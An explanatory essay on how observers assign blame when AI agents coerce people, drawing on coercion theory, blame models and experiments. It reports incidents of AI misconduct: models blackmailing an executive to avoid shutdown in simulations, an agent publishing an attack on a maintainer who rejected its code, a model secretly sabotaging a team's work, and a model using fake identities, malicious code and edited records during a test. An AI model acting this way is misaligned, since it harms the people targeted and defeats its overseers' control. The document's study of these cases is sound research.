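# How observers assign moral blame when AI agents coerce humans

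## What coercion and blame are, and how blame is measured

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by acting on its own, for example by sending messages, running code, or moving files or money. Its messages can include threats. When a person gives in to a threat, observers (third parties who neither made the threat nor received it) may blame any of several parties: the agent itself; the developer, which built the model or system; the deployer, which offers it for use; the operator, who set this particular agent running and can stop it; and the person who did what the agent demanded. The developer and deployer may be the same company.

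How observers judge such cases is a question for moral psychology, which studies how people make moral judgments, whether or not those judgments are right. The field has decades of experiments on blame between humans, a shorter record on machines, and very little on machines that threaten people. There appears to be no experiment that keeps a threat the same and changes only whether a human or a machine makes it, so much has to be inferred from studies of other harms, such as car crashes and hacked bank accounts. Those inferences require exact terms, because a study of "responsibility" for a crash may have measured something quite different from blame for a threat.

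### What counts as coercion

Coercion is getting someone to do something by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Philosophers mostly work from an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry boils his analysis down to six conditions. He wrote them for the case in which one person stops another from acting. P coerces Q out of doing A if:

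1. P aims to keep Q from doing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim is that P will respond to A in a way that makes A less attractive to Q than holding back.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make the announced consequence less likely.

Suppose an engineer plans to report a safety fault, and a colleague threatens to send her private messages to her husband if she does. She believes him and keeps quiet, partly to keep the messages private. This case meets all six conditions. If she had kept quiet only because she had changed her mind about the fault, the last condition would fail, and the colleague would have threatened her without coercing her.

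"Worse off" is hard to define because it requires a point of comparison, which philosophers call the baseline. Threats and offers have the same logical form, since both attach a consequence to a choice. A robber will hurt a passerby if she keeps her valuables, and a salesman will withhold a holiday if the customer keeps his money. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, whereas the salesman is making an offer because people normally don't get a holiday without paying for it.

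Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but he recognized a problem with this. Suppose a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does A. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. To resolve such conflicts, Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. Another philosopher, Michael Gorr, wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case. The encyclopedia objects that a utility would then be coercing customers when it cuts them off for not paying, because they would prefer free electricity.

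Under the two-part test in Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987), a proposal is coercive if it threatens to leave the target worse off than she morally ought to be, which usually means violating her rights, and if she has no reasonable choice except to give in. The second part screens out trivial threats. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the opposing view that coercion need not be wrongful. On this view, a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" is both legitimate and coercive. Blackmail is also hard to explain with a moral baseline, because the threatened act may be entirely proper, such as reporting a crime to the police. Some theorists answer that the wrong lies in tying a legitimate act to an unrelated demand.

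Nozick's fifth condition makes "coerce" a success verb, so if the target refuses, there was only an attempt. Most theorists agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who disagree can argue that success sometimes depends on the target's mood that day. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* uses the label "coercee-focused" for accounts like Nozick's, which explain coercion through the change in the target's situation. When assigning blame, an observer who is judging the maker of a threat has little reason to care whether it worked, but one who is judging the target needs it to have worked, since otherwise she did nothing to judge.

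Almost all theorists, Kiener writes, assume that a person or group can coerce someone but mere circumstances cannot. A flood that drives a family out of its house, for example, does not coerce them. The definition of coercion alone does not settle whether an AI agent that writes "pay or I publish" is more like a robber or more like a flood.

### What coercion is not

An agent, human or machine, coerces a software engineer when it tells her that it will publish an article attacking her unless she approves a change to her code. By contrast, showing her that the change makes the program faster is persuasion. Falsely telling her that the security team has already approved it is deception. Telling her the night before a deadline how disappointed her teammates will be, in order to make her feel guilty, is manipulation. Grabbing her hand and pressing the key with it is physical force, and she has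 not acted at all. Publishing the article after she refuses, without first giving her a condition she could have met to avoid it, is retaliation.

These categories overlap in real cases. Some writers count physical force as a form of coercion, and Kiener describes an argument that even a nudge can become coercive if it imposes a heavy enough psychological burden. The example is a mirror that researchers in El Paso fixed inside shopping carts, which may shame obese shoppers. Retaliation against one person can also serve as a threat to the next.

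A bluff can be both deceptive and coercive. Under Nozick's conditions, an agent that could never carry out its threat can still coerce, as long as the target believes the threat. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrong than a deliberately false warning about harm from some other source, and wrong in a different way. "Approve this or I will delete your files" and "approve this or a virus will delete your files" may both be lies with the same effect on the engineer, but only the first speaker poses as the source of the danger.

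### Five judgments about one act

A blackmailer threatens to publish intimate photographs of a hospital clerk unless she sends him a patient's file. She sends the file, and he posts it online. An observer can make at least five separate judgments about what the clerk did.

Wrongness concerns the act, whoever did it, and sending a patient's file to a stranger is wrong. Causal responsibility concerns what brought the outcome about, and her sending the file was one of the causes. Blame is a judgment that someone is at fault, and most people would presumably blame her less than a clerk who had sold the file. The threat is an excuse, a reason that lowers the agent's blame but leaves the act wrong. A justification is a reason that, if accepted, makes the act right or permissible. The observer might also hold that she carries a little blame but deserves no punishment. Legal liability can fall on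 a different party. In a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving AI, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the American doctrine of vicarious liability, which adds an employee's whole share of liability to the employer's. Where it applies, the hospital may have to pay the patient even if nobody thinks the hospital did anything wrong.

The psychologist Mark Alicke (2000) gives a starker case of liability without fault in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*. The manager of a food plant follows every safety precaution and is still legally responsible when tainted meat goes out. Conversely, selfishness and rudeness attract plenty of blame but are mostly not legal matters.

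Ordinary people distinguish between some of these judgments. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) cites a study of lay definitions of blame in which fewer than 2% mentioned the wrongness of a behavior. The paper also points out that speakers are expected to have a warrant for blame, in the form of facts about the person. Someone can acceptably say "it's just wrong, I can't tell you why", while "he deserves blame, but I can't tell you why" sounds absurd.

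People also rate cause and blame differently when the agent is a machine. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants a story in which a user orders an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the system does it. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the system 62.2 as a cause and 47.4 for blame. They rated the user 82 as a cause and 86.7 for blame.

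Philosophers disagree about whether blame is primarily a judgment or an emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Pamela Hieronymi's view that it is primarily a judgment with R. Jay Wallace's view that it is primarily an emotion. In most of the experiments, participants report a judgment. Anger often accompanies that judgment, but people also get angry at things they do not blame, such as bad weather.

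### The path model of blame

Malle and colleagues offer the most explicit account of how people get from a bad event to blame. They had earlier called it a "step model", in Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), because each component builds on the one before. The 2014 version, the path model, runs as follows:

1. The observer detects an event that violates a norm.
2. The observer asks whether an agent, meaning a person or a group, caused it. If none did, the observer may be angry or sad, but blame has no target.
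3. The observer asks whether the agent brought the event about intentionally.
4. If so, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Good reasons bring blame down to a minimum, and bad ones push it up.
5. If the event was unintentional, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and whether the agent could have (capacity). Only a yes to both leads to blame.

The model's most distinctive claim is that observers look for different information after the third step, depending on their answer at that step. They follow the steps in order by default, but not always. In a school shooting, for example, they recognize the cause, the intention and the lack of any acceptable reason all at once.

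Observers can judge a human blackmailer in a few steps. Blackmail breaks a norm, he caused it by writing the threat, and nobody writes such a threat by accident. Observers then only have to consider his reasons. Greed increases the blame, but some observers would blame him less if he was trying to force a factory owner to stop poisoning a river.

If an AI agent takes his place, the norm violation is the same, but difficulties arise at the second step. Malle and colleagues note that even infants identify agents by cues such as self-propelled movement, and a program that writes its own emails easily meets that kind of criterion. Moral eligibility also requires that the norm apply to the agent and that the agent be able to understand norms, remember them and adjust its behavior to them. People withhold blame or reduce it sharply when those abilities are missing, as in infancy or some mental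 illnesses. Observers may well disagree about whether a language model has these abilities.

Intention is equally hard to judge. According to the same authors, people ordinarily call an act intentional when it involves desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness. Few people would deny that a capable AI system has the skill, but whether it has desire and awareness is more open to dispute. Observers who do attribute intention to the system must still decide whose reasons count, since a program that blackmails someone to finish a task may be serving a goal its operator gave it.

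The developer and operator typically did not intend the threat, so under the model observers judge them on the unintentional path, by their obligation and capacity to prevent it. Observers ask whether the company should have tested for the threat and whether the operator could have foreseen and stopped it. A single threat can therefore require observers to judge the machine on the intentional path and the people around it on the unintentional one. If no human meets the conditions for blame and the machine cannot bear responsibility either, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

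None of this assumes that machines have minds. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) call machines "moral agents" only to organize the findings and decline to say whether the label is correct. They conclude from their review of the experiments that people react to machines' harmful mistakes with anger and blame, much as they react to people's, even though anger and blame mean nothing to the machine.

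Malle and colleagues found good evidence for most of the model's steps separately, but little direct evidence on obligation, because most studies use stories in which the obligation is obvious. This gap matters here because people disagree about what developers and operators are obliged to prevent.

Nguyen and colleagues tested part of the model on stories involving AI. In their study, 199 American participants answered yes-or-no questions about causation, intention, obligation and capacity, then divided the fault for unintended harms. Among parties who caused the harm unintentionally, the model predicts more fault for someone who had both an obligation and the capacity to prevent it than for someone who had one or neither. In 84.0% of the relevant pairs, the party the model ranked higher received at least as much fault as the other, compared with 57.6% when the researchers shuffled the shares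 at random. But parties with identical answers received shares within 10 points of each other in only 37.3% of pairs, compared with 26.9% after shuffling. The model is therefore good at predicting who gets more blame but poor at predicting how much. Because the harms were unintended, the test also left out reasons, the step in the model that matters most for a threat.

### When blame comes first

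Alicke's culpable control model is the main rival. It accepts that people look at the evidence, and sorts that evidence into three kinds of control: whether the person chose the behavior freely, whether the behavior caused the outcome, and whether the person wanted and foresaw the outcome. But it holds that observers also have quick, partly unconscious reactions to the event and the people in it, before and while they examine the evidence. If the reaction is negative, they interpret the evidence to support blame by exaggerating the person's control, lowering the standard of proof, or looking for facts that fit. Alicke calls this blame validation. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018), a later statement of the view, describes blame as an "automatic species of moral judgment" that can overwhelm the tendency to forgive.

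The best-known evidence comes from an experiment about a speeding driver who has an accident. Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, told some participants that the driver was hurrying home to hide a vial of cocaine and others that he wanted to hide an anniversary present for his parents. Participants named the driver as the primary cause more often in the cocaine version, even though his motive has no bearing on the physics of the crash. A defender of the path model could reply that people took "primary cause" to mean "the one most at fault", and a single question cannot rule that out. Malle and colleagues also do not deny that emotion and motivation play a part. They hold that the model's steps describe which information people use, whether or not they use it fairly.

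The two accounts suggest different interpretations when observers rate a company as a strong cause of its AI agent's threat. In the path model, the rating is an input to their blame, while in Alicke's model it may partly result from a dislike of the company that they already had.

### How researchers measure blame

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short story and rate the people, companies or machines in it. In the basic design, researchers write two or more versions of the story that differ in one detail and assign participants to them at random. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a reliable difference in their ratings comes from that detail.

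Carro and Lagnado's two studies show why it helps to compare versions of a story. In the first, 50 people read a single story in which a user asks an AI system to generate money and the system decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Mean blame was 78.4 for the system and 45 for the user, but researchers can't tell from one version what caused the gap. Carro and Lagnado list three possible causes: the system was closer to the outcome, it was the one that broke a norm, and participants may have credited it with intent and foresight. Their second study used three versions that varied how much the user had specified, to examine one possible factor, the system's autonomy.

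The two blame scores add up to 123.4, which is possible because each party was rated on its own scale. Nguyen and colleagues instead had participants, acting as jurors, divide 100 percentage points of fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Separate scales let an observer blame everyone heavily or nobody much, whereas with a fixed total, giving the AI system more points leaves fewer for the others. Shares also don't show how much blame an observer assigned overall. Scores of 78.4 and 45 become shares of about 64 and 36, but so do scores of 39.2 and 22.5, which are half as high. In a fixed-sum study, a finding that people "blame the machine less" may therefore mean that they blame the company more.

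Which format is better depends on the case. Two people who plan a blackmail together can both be fully to blame, and separate scales allow for that. Courts that apportion damages need shares, because the victim's loss is a fixed sum.

People also seem to divide blame even when nobody asks them to. When Carro and Lagnado split the AI system in their story into a language model that planned and a tool that acted, mean blame for the user fell from 49.7 to 28.2. Participants rated blame on separate scales and were not told to make the ratings add up. The two means come from separate studies with separately recruited participants, so the size of the drop should be treated with some caution.

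A third format restricts the choice further. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) used a single slider with "you" at one end, the AI at the other and "equal" in the middle. It had separate items for whom the outcome depended on, who was most responsible and who should take most of the punishment. Such a slider shows which of the two people assign more to, but not how severely they judge either one, and it leaves out the developer. The participants were also judging their own part in a team, so they were not observers.

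Small changes to a scenario can reverse the result. In the driving studies that Bonnefon and colleagues review, people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, but when car and driver both fail to avoid the same collision, people typically blame the human more. An AI agent that makes a threat while its operator looks away could resemble either case.

Vignettes also tell participants things that no bystander would know. Participants read what the user asked for and what the system did, whereas people in a real dispute would start by arguing about both. Carro and Lagnado drew their participants from Britain and the United States, and they caution that their method records what people report, which may differ from what they do. Malle and colleagues distinguish blame as a private judgment from blame as a public act, for which others can demand reasons. A participant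 who gives an AI system 78 points out of 100 has made only the private judgment and faces no consequences for it. The rating does not show whether that person would complain to the company, sue it, or stop using the product.

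## AI agents that have pressured people, and whether observers see coercion

Researchers who write vignettes decide whether the machine makes a threat, but observers of real events have to work that out from blog posts, incident reports and news stories. Three episodes from 2025 and 2026 show how hard this can be. The clearest threat was made to a fictional person in a simulation. Two agents later put pressure on real people, but neither made an obvious threat, so calling either case coercion requires some argument.

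### The blackmail simulations of 2025

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published tests in which language models from several companies worked as agents in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a company's email learned that the man about to shut it down was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, look back on these tests and mention other scenarios involving corporate espionage and murder.

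This kind of blackmail has the form Nozick's conditions require, because the threat makes the shutdown less attractive to the man who ordered it. But no real person read the message, believed it or gave in to it. The tests therefore show models attempting coercion, but provide no evidence of how a human target or an observer would respond. They also do not establish whether the model had an aim in Nozick's sense.

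Anthropic returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes the blackmail as one of several problems that came up when the company first assessed a family of models for such behavior during training. The company partly blamed science fiction, according to the Ars Technica story *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, because models learn from internet text that includes many stories about AI systems turning on people. The later stages of Anthropic's training had relied on human feedback about chat conversations, which the company considered sufficient for models that mostly chatted. As a remedy, it proposed more training on synthetic stories in which an AI behaves ethically.

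An observer who accepts this explanation may see the AI as a program repeating a familiar plot rather than as a blackmailer. The explanation doesn't rule out intent, since a person who learned extortion from films would still intend it. But it draws attention to the training, and so to the company that did it.

Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress by newer models on the original tests. Their own simulations in 2026 found different failures, such as secretly changing code or helping a user conceal fraud. In one scenario, a research team at an AI company overruled an agent's objections to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then secretly altered the team's work in 11 of 20 runs. The researchers adjusted their scenarios until they found failures, so these figures do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Secret sabotage is also not coercion,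 because people cannot give in to something they don't know about.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human to take part in every new contribution, to limit the burden on its volunteers, and Shambaugh had written up this task so that beginners could learn from it. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets language models act with broad permissions and little supervision. After the rejection, the agent researched Shambaugh and published an attack on him of about 1,100 words. Shambaugh did not accept the code, and in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) he describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting it.

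Shambaugh estimates that people who sided with the agent wrote about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet, mostly where someone had linked the agent's post directly. People who had read his account or the full discussion of the code were less likely to agree with the agent. He thinks the attack worked because it was well written and emotionally compelling, and because nobody has time to check every claim they read.

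This is a rough estimate by the target of the attack, based on the comments he happened to see. It also can't show that the agent's post changed anyone's mind, because people who already disliked the project's policy may have been more likely to share the post. Still, it suggests that some observers viewed the agent as a contributor with a grievance, while Shambaugh thought it was applying pressure. Some of the news coverage available to observers was also inaccurate. Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them.

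The comments under Shambaugh's own posts are just as divided. One reader mocked him for fighting with software, since there was "NO ONE THERE". Another replied that this was the whole problem, because the damage could still be real. Someone else considered the agents victims. Another reader thought it mattered a great deal who was behind the post, and suspected that the operator had arranged it to punish Shambaugh and scare other maintainers into complying.

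The operator then came forward anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh published in a later post of the *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* series. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator kept it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

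The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people usually need to get a model to misbehave. The operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared, and the agent could edit the file.

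Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. As evidence that the agent acted on its own, he notes that it was active for 59 hours without a break and produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them. But nobody can verify the operator's anonymous statement, and the operator had good reason to understate their role.

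Readers criticized the operator's statement. One compared the operator to someone who pulls a trigger without looking and then denies responsibility for whatever the bullet hits. Another compared the operator to someone who leaves a gun where a monkey could find it. In the first comparison, the agent is the gun, a tool, so any coercion would have to be the operator's. In the second, the agent is the monkey, which acts by itself, although few people would hold it morally responsible.

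The attack looks more like retaliation than a threat under the definition of coercion used here. The agent published the post only after Shambaugh had refused the code, and he reports no earlier warning and no offer of a choice between accepting the code and being attacked. He calls it retaliation himself, though he also believes the agent was trying to change his decision.

Lynch and colleagues write in their summary that the agent published the piece "to coerce him into reversing the decision". That is right only if the post carried an implied demand, such as "accept the code and this will stop". Whether such a demand is a threat depends again on Nozick's baseline problem. Judged against what Shambaugh was entitled to, it is a threat, like the slave owner's proposal to skip a beating, because he was entitled not to be attacked in the first place. Judged against his situation once the attack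 was online, it looks like an offer, because ending the attack would have left him better off.

Even so, the case would probably fail Wertheimer's test, which requires that the target have no reasonable choice except to give in. Shambaugh could leave the code out and answer in public, and he did both. The agent's later conduct doesn't fit a demand very well either. It published an apology during the same 59 hours but left the attack online. Someone using the post as leverage would more likely have offered to take it down.

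Other maintainers have more reason to feel threatened, because they have seen what can happen after a maintainer rejects an agent's code. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people. When other maintainers decide whether to accept the next agent's code, they may take the February attack as a warning, even if nobody meant it as one.

### The fake accounts in the British test

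In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running seven models on cybersecurity challenges. It gave them internet access and turned off some safety filters to find out the most they could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs took actions against real people and organizations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

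In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer recognized the code as malicious and rejected it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

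The agent clearly put pressure on the maintainer, but AISI does not describe a threat. The fake accounts misled him about who wanted the change, which combined deception with social pressure. If he had approved the code, he would have done so because he was fooled, not because he feared what would happen if he refused. AISI uses the terms "social engineering" and "deception". Calling this coercion would require the broad view that Kiener describes, on which a heavy enough psychological burden can be coercive, and evidence that the maintainer's burden was heavy enough.

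Because of the fake identities, anyone who followed the discussion at the time would have seen what looked like several people asking for approval. They could not have judged the machine differently from a human until they learned it was involved.

In October 2026, AISI published further findings about what the model was trying to do. During the test, Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this apparent mistake explained the attack. They recreated the situation without internet access and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

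After about four such additions, the model usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then told it not to attack in a new section of the summary, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm.

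Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 gave bad arguments for its view of the maintainer, and the clearly invalid ones all supported the conclusion that he was simulated. For example, it treated signs that he used AI coding tools as evidence that he was an AI. The researchers suspect that the model's training favored finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about its training needed to confirm this.

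They also ran a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rate was 1% or less for three newer Anthropic models: Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. These models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell how much the models' behavior had really improved.

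An observer who hears only that the model described its targets as simulated might excuse it, as they might excuse an actor who fires a gun he believes is a prop. The experiments make that excuse less convincing, because the model could give the right answer and attacked anyway. It is harder to tell whether the model "knew" what it was doing. Its answers to questions conflicted with its conduct during the task in a way that would be strange in a person, and the researchers had to rely on the model's own written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its behavior.

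Some expert observers focused on the people in charge. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this incident with similar ones at AI companies. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI accepted part of the responsibility. It had left internet access open, had no monitoring designed to follow the test live, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

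### Whether people recognize domination by a machine

None of these cases shows how a typical observer would classify a machine's behavior. The closest experimental evidence comes from *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022), which uses the six types of moral violation in Moral Foundations Theory: harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion (defying an authority), degradation and oppression (dominating or bullying someone). Oppression is the closest of the six to coercion.

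Maninger and Shank took 18 short scenarios about human wrongdoers that other researchers had already tested, and replaced the wrongdoer in each with a machine. A mother who forces her daughter to enroll as a pre-med student became an aptitude program that forces a girl to enroll. A pastor who bans bright colors in church became an automated HR system that bans them at work. In another scenario, a robot turns its back while its user questions its work.

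In the first study, 135 participants each read six machine scenarios, one for each type of violation. They rated how wrong the act was and how much they blamed the machine, then chose the type of violation that best described it or answered that it wasn't morally wrong. Maninger and Shank compared the answers with the earlier data on humans. The comparison was loose because the earlier data came from different people, recruited years before, and because a mother's relationship with a girl differs from an aptitude program's.

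The second study fixed both problems. Maninger and Shank turned the machine scenarios back into human ones and changed as little else as possible, so an adviser now forced the girl to enroll. They randomly assigned 281 participants to read about either humans or machines. The table gives the percentage of answers in this study that picked the type of violation the scenario was meant to show.

| Intended violation | Human | Machine |
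|---|---|---|
| Harm | 69.0% | 64.7% |
| Unfairness | 76.6% | 71.4% |
| Betrayal | 49.0% | 44.1% |
| Subversion | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Degradation | 50.3% | 42.6% |
| Oppression | 52.7% | 34.4% |

Only the differences for subversion and oppression were statistically significant. In the first study, the difference for subversion was even larger (71.3% for humans and 18.9% for machines), but the difference for oppression (63.0% and 47.8%) was not quite significant.

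In the second study's oppression scenarios, participants were about as likely to see nothing morally wrong when a machine acted (34.4%) as when a human did (32.3%), and their average wrongness ratings were also about the same. But they more often classified the machine's act as a violation other than oppression (31.1%, compared with 12.1% for the human). In the subversion scenarios, participants were about twice as likely to see nothing wrong when a machine acted (39.1%) as when a human did (18.1%).

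The subversion result may matter for the Shambaugh case. Maintainers have authority over what goes into their project, and an agent that attacks a maintainer for rejecting its contribution defies that authority. If observers are slow to see defiance in a machine, some may treat such an attack as an ordinary complaint.

There is little evidence on oppression. One of the three original scenarios turned out to be about unfairness when a machine was involved. That left only the pre-med and bright-colors stories, neither of which contains an explicit threat. Even when a human HR coordinator imposed the ban in the colors story, only 29.8% of participants in the second study saw oppression. The experiments also predate today's AI agents. They used machines such as kiosks and smart home systems, which could not have researched a man's past and published an essay about him.

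### The argument from intention

One possible explanation for these results would apply to threats as well:

1. Coercion requires an intention to make someone comply.
2. Observers doubt that machines have intentions.
3. So when a machine makes a threat, observers see harm or a malfunction, not coercion.

Nozick's analysis supports the claim that coercion requires intention, since his first condition is that the coercer has an aim. The common view that a flood cannot coerce a family also supports it. AISI writes that its agent "pursued its goal persistently" and that deception emerged as a by-product. Whether such an agent has an aim depends on the definition. A program that sends threats because threats get results has an aim if an aim is just a goal that guides behavior, but it may not if an aim requires conscious desire. The question matters less in accounts of coercion that focus on the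 target, because a person who believes a threat faces the same choice whatever sent it.

The argument also assumes that ordinary observers, like philosophers, require an intention before they call something coercion. They might instead call it coercion whenever the target gives in out of fear. The studies described here do not test which they do.

Participants in Maninger and Shank's second study judged machines' acts intentional much less often than humans' acts (44.2% versus 81.7% of the time, across all six types of violation). Still, they attributed intention to the machine in nearly half of their answers, even when the machine was a kiosk. They had to choose between two kinds of intentional act and two kinds of unintentional act, so participants who thought that intention doesn't apply to machines at all had no way to say so.

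Observers may have less doubt about an explicit threat. A robot that turns its back on its user could be malfunctioning, but an agent that writes "cancel the shutdown or I will tell your wife" is making a clear demand. The commenters who sided with MJ Rathbun also seem to have treated it as having a point of view. However, the reader who told Shambaugh that there was no one there had seen the same kind of fluent, indignant writing and was not persuaded.

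The reported data do not fully support this conclusion. Participants who saw no oppression often chose another moral violation, which fits the idea that they saw harm. But the figures combine all the other violations, so they do not show how many people chose harm. Participants also could not choose malfunction as an answer. And Maninger and Shank do not report whether the participants who doubted the machine's intention were the ones who declined to call its act oppression, as they would be if the argument were right.

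One of their analyses even counts slightly against the argument. In the oppression scenarios, once the researchers controlled for the other factors, judgments of the wrongdoer's ability to change the outcome reliably predicted how much participants blamed the wrongdoer, but judgments of intention did not. That analysis used only 180 ratings and concerned blame, not the choice of label, so it can't rule the argument out.

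Social position could explain the same results. Maninger and Shank point out that oppression and subversion both depend on a hierarchy, and that people do not usually think of machines as part of one. An aptitude program has no rank over a student, and a robot that ignores its user is not a disloyal subordinate. This account fits their results at least as well as the one based on intention, since it explains why the label changed for these two violations and not reliably for the other four. It also predicts that observers will recognize coercion more readily as companies give AI agents real power over people, such as the power to decide who gets a job interview or a refund.

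Observers might also see coercion and attribute it to a human. Maninger and Shank mention ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. People see this as extortion and blame the criminals who sent it. The reader who suspected MJ Rathbun's operator of intimidating other maintainers reasoned similarly. Coercion is harder to attribute to the operator when the operator really didn't know about the threat. If the machine has no intentions and no human intended the threat either, then on Nozick's account nobody coerced the target, even if she gave in out of fear.

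No experiment appears to have directly compared human and AI blackmailers, threateners or enforcers. Researchers could show all participants the same threatening message, telling half that a person sent it and half that an AI agent did. They would then ask separately whether the sender meant to force the target to comply and whether the message was coercive. If participants saw the same intention in both senders but called only the human's message coercive, doubts about whether the AI had intentions could not explain the difference.

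## Whether a machine is blamed less than a human for the same act

Without a direct comparison of human and machine threats, the best evidence comes from experiments on other harms. Some participants read that a person caused a harm and others read that a machine caused the same harm, and any difference between their blame ratings is a human-machine asymmetry. People blame the machine more in some studies, less in others, and about equally in a few, so applying these results to threats requires working out what determines the direction of the asymmetry.

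### More blame for the machine

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used two dilemmas. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. Each participant read what either a human or an AI decided, then rated the decision on 100-point scales.

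In the first experiment, 195 undergraduates read the trolley dilemma and blamed the AI more than the human (44.0 versus 31.6), whether or not the agent used the switch. But they did not reliably rate the AI's behavior as more wrong or less permissible. In the second, 194 other students read the footbridge dilemma and blamed the AI and the human similarly. They blamed both more for pushing than for holding back. In the third, 236 students read both dilemmas. The table shows mean blame in all three experiments.

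| Dilemma | Human acts | Human refrains | AI acts | AI refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley (experiment 1) | 31.4 | 31.9 | 46.3 | 41.6 |
| Footbridge (experiment 2) | 52.3 | 39.2 | 54.0 | 36.9 |
| Trolley (experiment 3) | 47.7 | 34.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Footbridge (experiment 3) | 62.0 | 41.2 | 56.9 | 38.9 |

In the third experiment, participants blamed the AI fewer than 4 points more than the human in the trolley dilemma, down from about 12 points earlier. The test of whether the human-AI difference depended on the dilemma fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence for the main finding, that people blame an AI more than a human in the trolley case, therefore comes mostly from one experiment with fewer than 200 students.

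Zhang, Wu and colleagues speculate that pushing a man to his death provokes a strong emotional reaction, which draws attention to the act, whereas pulling a switch leaves people calm enough to consider who is making the decision. People also seem to dislike machines making such decisions at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found this aversion across driving, law, medicine and the military, and they attribute it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. Aversion could explain the trolley result, but it can't by itself explain why the difference disappeared in the footbridge case, where the AI was also deciding who would die.

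*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared how much people blamed human and automated drivers whose mistakes caused crashes. In the first study, 198 participants read six stories about either human or automated drivers, in either simple or complex situations. A second study, with 317 participants, added unfamiliar situations. Participants in both studies blamed the automated drivers more overall, although the second study's result for simple situations was inconclusive. They blamed both kinds of driver less for mistakes in harder situations.

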